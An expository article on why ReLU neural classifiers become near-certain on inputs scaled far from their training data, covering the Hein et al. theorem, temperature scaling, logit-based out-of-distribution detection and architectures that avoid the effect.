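# Must neural classifiers be overconfident far from their training data?

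## What does it mean for a classifier to be confident far from its training data?

A neural classifier is a function fitted to labelled examples. It takes an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. A network trained on handwritten digits, for example, has ten classes, whose probabilities sum to 1. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's *confidence*. People use it to decide whether to act on a prediction, so its value matters most when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

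Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved the best-known theoretical result on inputs far from the training data in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They showed that, for a very common family of networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number drives the confidence towards 1. In experiments with photographs and text, however, confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. Whether these findings contradict each other depends on what "far" means, and we need to know the right answer for an input to judge whether high confidence on it is a defect.

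### Logits, softmax and confidence

A feedforward classifier passes its input, a list of numbers x, through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a non-linear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer applies only weights and biases. Its outputs are the *logits*, one raw score per class, which can take any value.

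The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, class k receives

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Dividing top and bottom by the exponential of the largest logit gives the confidence in a more useful form:

confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)),

where the sum runs over the other classes and each *logit gap* is the largest logit minus that class's logit. The absolute size of the logits has dropped out. An example with three classes:

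| Logits | Gaps | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 and 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 102, 101, 100 | 1 and 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 3 and 6 | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 10 and 20 | 0.99995, 0.00005, about 0 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit leaves them unchanged. Multiplying every logit by 3 or 10 multiplies those differences by the same factor. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a factor of 10 can turn a small lead for one class into a probability near 1.

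Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the *cross-entropy* loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41 for the first row of the table and 0.00005 for the last. If the third class is correct, the loss for the last row is 20. Averaged over the whole distribution that produced the data, the loss is smallest exactly when the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. But on a finite training set, as they point out, a network that already classifies nearly every example correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. The loss also includes terms only from training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain the probabilities at an input far from all of them.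 Those probabilities are whatever the fitted function happens to give there.

### Far in scale and far in content

An input is *far in scale* when its feature values are much larger than any in the training data. For example, entering a blood-test result in the wrong unit can make the value a thousand times too large. A less obvious example is elapsed time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) discusses the theorem for models that predict a patient's disease from brain scans and elapsed time, where predicting for a later date requires a larger input. On synthetic and real data, the predictions had already settled to their limiting distribution a few years past the last observation, so a model can reach its limiting behavior without extremely large inputs.

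An input is *far in content* when it differs in kind from the training data but each of its feature values lies within the usual range. For a digit classifier, a greyscale photograph of a truck is far in content, though each pixel is still a number between 0 and 1. A 28 by 28 picture made of such pixels, treated as a vector, has a length of at most √784 = 28. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded set of inputs and that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images.

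Researchers call both kinds of input *out-of-distribution*, meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data, and the shared name has caused much confusion. The theorems are about scale, while most of the experiments change the content, usually by training a network on one set of images and testing it on another. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, explained the difference and asked whether an image of a digit should count as out-of-distribution when its pixel intensity is magnified, which doesn't change what digit it shows.

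### Why anyone wants low confidence there

Low confidence is useful because a person or another system can take over. In Guo and colleagues' examples, a car should rely more on its other sensors when braking if its detection network cannot confidently determine whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic network should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, add the example of a post office that sorts letters by postal code, where a person can read the hard-to-read ones.

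The classifier usually hands a case over when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is set by the rewards and penalties for each outcome. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, used a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p exceeds 0.8. A classifier that reports 0.99 on every strange input never hands any of them to the doctor.

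### What would the right answer be?

The most common standard is the uniform distribution, which gives each of K classes a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues adopt it, and *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) uses it to define "knowing when it does not know". *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) trains networks towards it under the name "zero confidence". The standard works well for the handover rule, since a probability of 0.1 on each of ten digits falls below any sensible threshold. It is stranger as a statement of belief, because it depends on how somebody drew up the list of classes. A classifier with a hundred dog breeds and one class for cars would meet the standard by rating an unknown object a hundred times more likely to be a dog than a car.

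Using class frequencies avoids that oddity. If a classifier must give the same answer for every input, the answer with the lowest average cross-entropy is the share of each class in the training data, which Kang and colleagues describe as the maximally cautious prediction. If 90% of patients in the data are healthy, always answering 0.9 healthy and 0.1 sick has an average cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for always answering one half each. But the cautious answer now has confidence 0.9, so a system that calls the doctor only when confidence is below 0.8 would not call. The two standards agree when the classes are balanced but can differ widely otherwise.

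Both are fallbacks for a classifier that has learned nothing about the region in question, but sometimes what it has learned does apply there. A classifier trained on whether shelves broke under loads of 1 to 100 kilograms should be almost certain that a shelf will break under 100 tonnes, and a uniform prediction would be unreasonable. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) discusses when this kind of extrapolation succeeds. ReLU networks become linear along any direction from the origin, which is wrong for most non-linear relationships and right where the true relationship is linear. Training data alone cannot show which case holds. For example, plants that grew better with more water throughout the training range will drown at a thousand times the amount.

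A prior question is whether the input has a true label at all. Kang and colleagues assume that it does. A pencil sketch of a dog is a dog, so a perfect classifier would be confident about it, and low confidence is only second best. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) instead assumes that out-of-distribution inputs belong to none of the trained classes, and adds an extra class for them. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, also recommend an explicit "reject" class over uniform outputs. On that view, high confidence far from the training data is acceptable if it is confidence in the reject class.

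A reject class also separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single confidence value combines. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from classes that overlap, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little training data like the input. Pearce and colleagues illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, which should get low confidence even though such scrawls are ordinary members of the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to criticize the many detectors that treat high uncertainty about the label as a sign of unfamiliarity.

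Calling a classifier "overconfident" therefore requires a standard. Confidence approaching 1 is too high by the uniform standard, and also by the class-frequency standard whenever the training data contain more than one class. Whether it is too high by the standard of justified extrapolation depends on what is true far from the training data. It is correct for the shelf, but for the plants it is correct only if the network happens to pick the right class.

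### Miscalibration and adversarial examples

Neural networks also have a reputation for overconfidence on ordinary data, which is a separate issue. A classifier is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of every 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are right. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate on test photographs, while an older five-layer network was well calibrated. However, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites later work in which recent models, especially those without convolutions, are among the best calibrated.

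Good calibration on test data tells us little about inputs far from the training data, because calibration is averaged over inputs from the test distribution. Inputs with values a thousand times too large almost never occur in that distribution, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on the test set and still have confidence 1 on all such inputs. For milder shifts, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution.

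Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of digit images by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read such digits, so the right answer is clear and the network's confidence can be judged against it. Each altered image also stays close to a real one.

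### What researchers had noticed before 2019

The same paper has an appendix on "rubbish" inputs, which a human would place in none of the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred a nearly uniform output for such inputs. They fed random Gaussian noise to a digit network and counted any probability above 0.5 as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, and average confidence on those errors was 92.8%. They attributed this to linearity, because linear models give more extreme predictions far from the data, "with larger norms yielding more confidence". Their noise was far from the data in both senses. Many of its values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and a typical sample has a length of about 28, the same as an all-white image.

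In the same month, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented "fooling images", which no human can recognise but a network assigns to a familiar class. An evolutionary search kept and mutated the highest-scoring images, and within 50 generations it had found static-like patterns that a digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. The search selected for such images, so the result shows that they exist but is little evidence of how often one would encounter them. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier divides the entire input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region the training examples occupy. After 15 rounds of training the digit network to put fooling images in a separate class, the search was still finding new ones.

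Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the problem with a sketch in 2015. A curve fitted to the training data keeps rising beyond it, and softmax converts the curve's high value at a distant point into a probability of 1. They called this "unjustified high confidence".

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), a digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise and 87% on greyscale photographs. It was more confident still on real digits, and a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen photograph about 95% of the time. Its confidence was therefore informative for ranking inputs, even though the level was misleading. The level also varies from network to network. Hein and colleagues trained a different digit classifier that averaged 99.1% confidence on digits and only 49.2% on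 greyscale photographs from the same source.

Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) made the observation closest to the theorem in *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*. They multiplied all the pixel values of one photograph by 0.7, 1 and 1.3, and the network's confidence rose from 0.879 to 0.925 to 0.969. They also proved that multiplying every logit by the same number above 1 raises the top probability, as in the table above. In a purely linear classifier, or a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input scales the logits by the same factor, so the proof shows that scaling up the input raises confidence. For networks in general, they argued only that the vector of logits gets longer, which doesn't guarantee higher confidence. The logits 10 and 9.5 form a longer vector than 2 and 0, but they give a confidence of 0.62 instead of 0.88. Confidence depends on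 the gap between the logits, and their argument didn't show that this gap grows.

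## Why does a ReLU classifier become certain as an input is scaled up?

Hein and colleagues proved that, under one mild condition, the logit gaps of a ReLU network grow without limit as nearly any input is scaled up. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes an affine function on each. As an input is scaled up, it eventually stays inside a single region. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing logit eventually exceeds the others by an ever-larger margin.

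### A ReLU network is affine in pieces

An affine function has the form Vx + a, where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed. Each linear layer of a network is affine, and chaining affine functions gives another affine function, so a network without activations would be affine everywhere. ReLU prevents this by multiplying positive values by 1 and negative values by 0, so for a given input each hidden unit is either on or off. For a fixed on/off pattern, applying a layer of ReLUs is equivalent to multiplying by a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros.

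With two hidden layers, weights W₁, W₂, W₃, biases b₁, b₂, b₃, and D₁ and D₂ for the diagonal matrices, the logits are

W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out the brackets gives Vx + a, where

V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and a = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

Deeper networks only add more factors. D₁ and D₂ depend on the input only through the on/off pattern, so V and a stay the same until some unit switches. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) point out in *Know Your Limits* that V is also the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each logit with respect to each input feature. The software that trains a network can therefore compute V at any input.

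A *linear region* is the set of all inputs that share one on/off pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example of a small network with two inputs x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, one output and no biases. Where x is positive and y is larger than x, the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off. The first layer then outputs x, y and 0, the second outputs y − x, y and 0, and the network's output is (y − x) − y = −x. On this region V is the row (−1, 0) and a is 0.

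The proof needs two facts about linear regions. The first is that there are finitely many, because N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on/off patterns. Most of those patterns never occur. In the example, six hidden units have 64 conceivable patterns, of which seven occur. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the regions of digit classifiers on planes through the origin and two training images. They found roughly N²/2 regions, which comes to 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. A network of that size has 2⁶⁰ conceivable patterns, or about a billion billion.

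Each region is also convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A first-layer unit is on exactly when w·x + b is positive, and the inputs that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Once the first-layer pattern is fixed, each second-layer unit receives an affine function of the input, so its condition also describes a half-space. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. The region is therefore the overlap of one half-space per hidden unit, and an overlap of half-spaces is always convex.

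Convexity depends on defining regions by their on/off patterns. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature, some of which merge neighbouring pieces with the same affine function. Hanin and Rolnick warn that the merged regions may not be convex. The small network above is an example. Its output equals −y at (−3, −1) and (3, 2), but at their midpoint, (0, 0.5), it is 0 instead of −0.5.

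### Every ray ends in one region

A ray is the set of inputs αx obtained by fixing x and increasing α without limit. Hein and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that every ray eventually enters some linear region and never leaves it. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray can change region only finitely many times, and it stays in the last one for all larger α.

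Neither the finite number of regions nor their convexity is enough alone to guarantee that the ray eventually stays in one region. Suppose the ray is cut into stretches of equal length, coloured red and blue in turn. If all the red stretches form one region and all the blue ones another, there are only two regions, but they aren't convex and the ray alternates between them forever. If each stretch is its own region, every region is convex, but there are infinitely many and the ray keeps entering new ones.

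With one hidden layer, the start of the last region is easy to find. Along the ray, each unit receives α(w·x) + b, which changes sign at most once, at α = −b/(w·x). The last region begins at the largest of these values. In deeper networks, a unit can switch on and off several times, and the lemma gives no estimate of how large α must be before the switching stops.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that trained ReLU networks become nearly linear soon after leaving the training range. They fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions just outside that range, along directions from the origin, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variance. For two-layer networks in an idealised setting with infinite width, infinitesimal training steps and squared loss, they also proved that the slope at distance t from the origin differs from its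 final value by an amount of order 1/t. Their networks predict numbers rather than classes, so a classifier's logits could plausibly become nearly linear just as early, but they did not show this.

An experiment in *Exactness at Inference* suggests why the onset is early. It fitted the curve x² with networks of twelve hidden units, each of which can add one bend to the output. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the error by a factor of about eight but raised the number of bends in use only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly helped training put the bends in better places. Bends that training places near the data cannot also bend the function farther out.

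### One logit outgrows the rest

If no region's matrix V in a ReLU network has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the probability of some class at αx tends to 1 as α goes to infinity (Theorem 3.1).

In the ray's last region, the logit of class k at the input αx is

α(vₖ·x) + aₖ,

where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Plotted against α, each logit is a straight line with slope vₖ·x. The class with the largest slope eventually has the largest logit, whatever the offsets aₖ are. Its gap to any other class l is α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ), which grows without limit because the difference in slopes is positive. Every term exp(−gap) in the formula for confidence therefore shrinks to zero, and the confidence tends to 1.

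The word "almost" allows for ties. Two classes have equal slopes only when (vₖ − vₗ)·x = 0. Since the rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this form a flat sheet through the origin with no volume, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. There are finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so there are finitely many sheets, and an input with continuous random noise lands on one with probability zero.

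The class with the highest score in the limit may differ from the class the network predicts for x itself. Before x is scaled up, the offsets can determine the prediction, and x may lie in a different region from its scaled-up versions, with different slopes.

The same calculation gives a rate. Let k be the winning class, m the smallest amount by which its slope exceeds another class's slope, and c the largest amount by which another class's offset exceeds aₖ. (If class k also has the largest offset, c is negative.) Every gap is then at least αm − c, and with K classes there are K − 1 gaps, so

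confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(c − αm)).

Solving for α shows that the confidence is at least 1 − ε once

α ≥ [c + log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)] / m,

provided that α is also large enough for the ray to have reached its last region. The remaining doubt shrinks exponentially: making ε ten times smaller adds only about 2.3/m to the required α. The number of classes matters little. For 99.9% confidence the logarithm is 9.1 with ten classes and 13.8 with a thousand.

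The slope gap m matters much more, and it depends on the direction of x. In directions where the two leading classes nearly tie, m is close to zero and the required α is very large, so no single scale makes the network confident in every direction. Within a region, the inputs for which the network remains uncertain between two leading classes form a band of fixed width around their boundary, and this band takes up a smaller share of all directions farther from the origin. Ulmer and Cinà mapped the uncertainty of a small trained classifier and found this pattern, with wide areas of constant certainty and exceptions along the decision boundaries.

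Hein and colleagues also tried the construction on trained image classifiers, scaling up random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. They always succeeded, and the median factor required ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 depending on the training set. The confidence rises because the logits grow without limit, not because of softmax alone. They also prove that classifiers built from radial basis functions, whose logits go to zero far from the data, approach uniform probabilities there.

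### An example with one input

A simple example is a classifier with a single input x and two logits, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1). Between −1 and 1, both logits are 0 and the confidence is 0.5. To the right of 1, the first logit is x − 1 and the second is 0, so the gap between them is x − 1. The left side is the mirror image.

| x | Logits | Confidence | Confidence with logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
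| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.731 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 9, 0 | 0.9999 | 0.711 |
| 100 | 99, 0 | 1 − 10⁻⁴³ | 0.99995 |

If all the training data lay between −2 and 2, the network would be at most 73.1% confident on that data but 99.99% confident at an input of 10.

We can check the rate formula on this example. For a ray starting at x = 1, the slopes are 1 and 0 and the offsets are −1 and 0, so m = 1 and c = 1. For 99.9% confidence, α must be at least 1 + log 999, or about 7.9. Starting at x = 0.5 halves the slope gap and doubles the required α to 15.8, so the scaled input reaches 99.9% confidence at the same point, x ≈ 7.9. The only exception is x = 0, which stays in the middle region for every α. Both rows of V are zero there, so the theorem's condition fails.

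### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The most common repair for miscalibrated networks is *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017. It divides every logit by a constant T, which the user picks so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. Every gap shrinks by the same factor, so reaching a given confidence requires a gap T times as large. In the rate formula both m and c shrink by the factor T, and the condition becomes

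α ≥ [c + T log((K − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)] / m.

With T = 10, the example reaches 99.9% confidence at x = 70.1 instead of 7.9. Any fixed T changes where the network becomes nearly certain, but its confidence still approaches 1 as the input is scaled up.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, measured how little temperature scaling helps. They trained networks to separate two easily confused classes, then fed them noise images multiplied by 100. For a pair of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, temperature scaling lowered average confidence from 96.3% to 90.5% on real test photographs, but only from 98.9% to 97.6% on the scaled noise. For a pair of digits, average confidence on the scaled noise was 100.0% both before and after. Dividing an already huge gap between class scores by a moderate temperature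 T barely changes the probability, so the correction affects ordinary inputs more than extreme ones.

With two classes, changing the temperature T does not change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence rises with the gap between the two logits at every T.

### Rejecting inputs with low confidence

Handing low-confidence cases to a person does not catch these inputs, because for any confidence threshold below 1, the theorem gives a scale beyond which the classifier answers without abstaining. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier in the example abstains when x is between −2.39 and 2.39 and answers everywhere else. If the training data lay between −2 and 2, it would pass every input in that range to a person and answer only inputs outside it.

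Real networks can also become more confident as an input becomes more extreme. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, trained a network to predict hospital deaths from the records of intensive-care patients. They then multiplied one variable at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000 and tested whether low confidence identified the altered records. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random altered record as stranger than a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. The scores were 0.479, 0.306 and 0.132 respectively, so records looked more normal to the detector as the alterations grew. Temperature scaling gave the same three scores because, with two classes, it doesn't change how records rank by confidence.

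In these tests, only one variable is scaled up, rather than the whole input as in the theorem, but Ulmer and Cinà proved a similar result for a single variable under additional conditions.

The theorem also applies to a network with a separate reject class. The network then has K + 1 classes, and its confidence in one of them still approaches 1 along almost every ray. It assigns inputs far along a ray to the reject class only if that class's logit has the largest slope there, and ordinary training examples do little to ensure that.

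### Can the logits reveal these inputs?

Hein and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that no method that uses only a classifier's output can recognise such inputs as unfamiliar. Whether this is right depends on what counts as the output.

For practical purposes, the list of probabilities does not distinguish a greatly scaled-up input from a very clear training example. As the input is scaled up, one class's probability approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, which is also roughly what the network outputs for the clear example. Rounding removes the remaining difference. With two classes and ordinary single-precision arithmetic, a computer stores the confidence as exactly 1 once the gap between the logits exceeds about 17, so gaps of 20 and 20,000 give the same result.

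The remark is wrong if the output is the list of logits. By the theorem's proof, the gap between the two logits is at least αm − c, which grows without limit as α increases. At least one of the two must have an absolute value of at least half the gap. A rule that flags any input with a logit larger than B in absolute value will therefore flag everything on the ray beyond α = (2B + c)/m. B can be set just above the largest absolute logit seen on held-out data. In the example, B = 5 flags every input beyond 6 in either direction.

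The limit has to apply to the logits' absolute values, because a limit on only the largest logit would not stop the confidence from approaching 1. If the two logits were 0 and −x, the confidence would tend to 1 as x grew, but the largest logit would stay at 0.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proved that if a network's last layer is linear and its confidence tends to 1 as an input grows, at least one activation in the last hidden layer must grow without limit. Based on this, they built a detector that measures how far the activations exceed a ceiling and adds the excess to an existing score. They set the ceiling 10% above the 99.9th percentile of the activations on held-out patients. On the altered hospital records, adding the excess to the confidence score raised its AUROC from 0.479 to 0.695, from 0.306 to 0.873 and from 0.132 to 0.936, so detection now improved as the alteration became more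 extreme.

Other detectors had used logits and failed on such inputs. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists two of them, the largest logit and the *energy*, which is roughly minus the largest logit. On the hospital records multiplied by 1,000, they scored 0.133 and 0.132, no better than confidence. Methods of this kind assume that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits than familiar ones, as *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, but the scaled-up records produce larger ones.

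For inputs whose content is far from the training data, that assumption often works. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) describes a photograph classifier that has confidence 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on a picture of a house number. The energies, −11.19 and −7.11, separate the two much better. But the rule treats lower energy as a sign of familiarity, so an input scaled up until its energy was −1,000 would count as more familiar than any real photograph.

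Reversing the rule would fix the extreme cases but make it fail on ordinary ones. On the hospital records, the reversed rule would score 0.868 at a factor of 1,000 but only 0.536 at a factor of 10, and it would classify the house number as familiar. A detector needs both a lower and an upper limit on the logits, because some unfamiliar inputs can produce logits that are too small and others logits that are too large.

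An upper limit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the classifier's output is still near-certain and a separate detector has to flag the input. The limit helps mainly with inputs whose scale is far from that of the training data. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues added their limit to the confidence score of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on pictures from other datasets, the AUROC rose only from 0.884 to 0.887.

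## What does the theorem assume, and does it cover deeper networks and other activations?

Hein and colleagues' theorem has four assumptions: inputs can grow without limit, no two rows of V are identical in any region, the input avoids a few exceptional directions, and the network ends in a linear layer followed by softmax. A ReLU network can violate the assumption about rows, and some that do give every class the same probability everywhere outside a bounded set, though ordinary training does not push networks toward this. The theorem holds at any depth, and the proof extends to the smooth activations GELU and SiLU. It does not extend to tanh or sigmoid networks, whose confidence levels off below 1, though sometimes only slightly.

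### Inputs that can grow without limit

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because the ray through an image may leave the set of valid images before it reaches its last region.

A bounded input space doesn't guarantee low confidence. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence, then projected them back into the valid range. Ordinarily trained networks still classified between 98.7% and 99.9% of the projected images, depending on the training set, with more than 95% confidence.

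*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* shows that the theorem still applies when only a few features can grow. In the Alzheimer's application, for example, elapsed time can increase indefinitely while the brain scan stays the same. The first layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the fixed features contribute a constant, which can be absorbed into the bias. This leaves a ReLU network whose only inputs are the growing features. The condition on rows then applies to this smaller network, where it is harder to satisfy because two classes might have different weights on the scan but the same weight on time.

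With one growing feature, each class's row is a single number. Ulmer and Cinà proved their version of the theorem for this case, assuming that V has no zeros and that the feature's column has no repeated entries. In a small classifier with two features, they found a zero in V at about 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in one unbounded region. Confidence can still approach 1 when V contains a zero, because a logit that stays constant can fall behind one that grows. It fails to approach 1 only if two or more classes tie for the largest slope. For example, if the feature's whole column is zero, every class ties and scaling the feature does not change the network's output.

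### No identical rows

If two classes have identical rows in the ray's last region, the gap between their logits stays at aₖ − aₗ however far the input moves along the ray. This doesn't matter if a third class has a larger slope, because its lead over both keeps growing. The proof needs only a single class with the largest slope, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

When several classes tie for the largest slope, the probabilities of all the others go to zero, and the tied classes split the total according to their offsets. Two tied classes with equal offsets end at 0.5 each, and ten end at 0.1 each. A tie keeps the limiting confidence below 1, but it can still be high. For example, two tied classes with offsets 3 and 0 end at 0.953 and 0.047.

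Hein and colleagues thought it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would have identical rows, unless its output was constant. They added that if identical rows did occur in one region, the theorem would fail only for points in that region. They concluded that only a different architecture can remove overconfidence far from the data.

### Almost every direction

Even when all the rows differ, the leading classes can tie in a few exceptional directions. Inputs with continuous random noise avoid these directions, but not all inputs have such noise. A vector of word counts, for example, contains a zero for every word that doesn't appear in the text. Scaling leaves those zeros unchanged, so only the columns of V for words that appear affect the slopes. If the two leading classes have the same entries in those columns, they tie even though their full rows differ.

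The theorem holds for almost every input, so it may fail on all vectors that are zero in a particular set of features, because those vectors have no volume in the full input space. We can recover the result for such an input by treating it as one in which only the non-zero features grow, provided the rows differ in those features' columns.

### A linear last layer followed by softmax

The proof assumes that logits can grow without bound. Suppose a ten-class network applied tanh to each logit and multiplied the result by 3. Every logit would lie between −3 and 3, so no two could differ by more than 6, and the confidence could never exceed about 0.978. This limit would also apply to ordinary inputs, including those for which higher confidence would be justified.

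The proof also needs softmax, because softmax depends on the differences between logits. If two classes have logits 2α and α, the difference is α, so softmax gives the first class a probability that tends to 1 as α grows. If each class's probability were instead proportional to 1 + ReLU(z), where z is its logit, the two probabilities would tend to 2/3 and 1/3.

Some classifiers apply a separate sigmoid to each logit, so the class probabilities need not sum to 1. If every logit falls without limit along a ray, every class's probability approaches 0, so the classifier effectively rejects the input. If any logit rises without limit, that class's probability approaches 1, as before.

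### ReLU networks that never become certain

Identical rows can occur, for example in a network with one input x and two logits, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 3) and 0. The first logit is 0 for negative x, rises to 3 at x = 3 and stays there. V is therefore all zeros in both outer regions, so its two rows are identical. The confidence is 0.5 for all negative x and 0.953 for all x above 3.

The first logit is x clipped to the range from 0 to 3. A ReLU network can therefore clip each of its features to a fixed range. If it does so in its first layer, its logits become constant along almost every ray. Its final confidence is then its confidence at a corner of the clipped range, which may be high.

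To get low confidence, we need logits that return to zero outside a bounded set. *First-order conditions for the optimal control of learning-informed nonsmooth PDEs* (2022) includes the theorem that ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise affine function, so some ReLU networks have such logits. But with two or more inputs, one hidden layer isn't enough. In *Approximation capabilities of neural networks on unbounded domains*, Wang and Qu (2019) proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, softplus or sigmoid units cannot compute a non-zero function on the plane whose absolute value has a finite integral. Every continuous function that is zero outside a bounded set has a finite integral, so these networks can't produce such logits unless the logits are zero everywhere.

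In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit bends the output along an entire infinite line, and units with different lines cannot cancel each other's bends. A function that is zero far away has no bends there, so the network cannot represent it unless it is zero everywhere. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) finds that this holds even with infinitely many hidden units, provided the function has finitely many pieces.

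A network with one hidden layer can still come as close as we like to equal class probabilities far from the data. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) proves that such networks can approximate any continuous function that tends to zero at infinity, with a single error bound for the whole input space. If that bound is 0.05 per logit, a two-class network's confidence far from the data is at most about 0.525.

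Two hidden layers can produce exact zeros. Let ‖x − c‖₁ be the sum of the absolute differences between the features of x and those of a chosen centre c. Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), a first layer with 2d units can compute this distance for d features. One unit in the second layer then computes

ReLU(1 − ‖x − c‖₁),

a bump that is 1 at the centre, falls to 0 at distance 1 and stays at 0 beyond that.

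Suppose each of ten classes has its own bump, multiplied by 10, and the bumps don't overlap. At the centre of a bump, the logits are 10 for one class and 0 for the other nine, so the confidence is 0.9996. Outside all the bumps, every logit is 0 and every class has probability 0.1. A network could also place a small bump around each training example. As long as identical inputs never had different labels, it would classify the whole training set with near-certainty and be completely uncertain elsewhere. Such a network would be useless on new data, because most new examples would fall outside the bumps. To be useful, the bumps would have to be wide enough to cover the ordinary examples of a class.

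*Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) shows that two hidden layers are enough to represent any continuous piecewise affine function of two inputs, with a number of units proportional to the function's number of pieces.

### Small changes to the weights

Some of these examples work only for perfectly tuned weights, and if all of them did, we could ignore them in practice. In the clipping example, the slopes of the two ReLU terms must cancel exactly. If the second term has a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 1, the logit gap beyond x = 3 becomes 0.01x + 2.97, and confidence reaches 99.9% at x ≈ 394. With a coefficient of 1.01, confidence in the other class eventually approaches 100%. Wang and Qu's construction has the same weakness, because the three slopes in ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) must also cancel.

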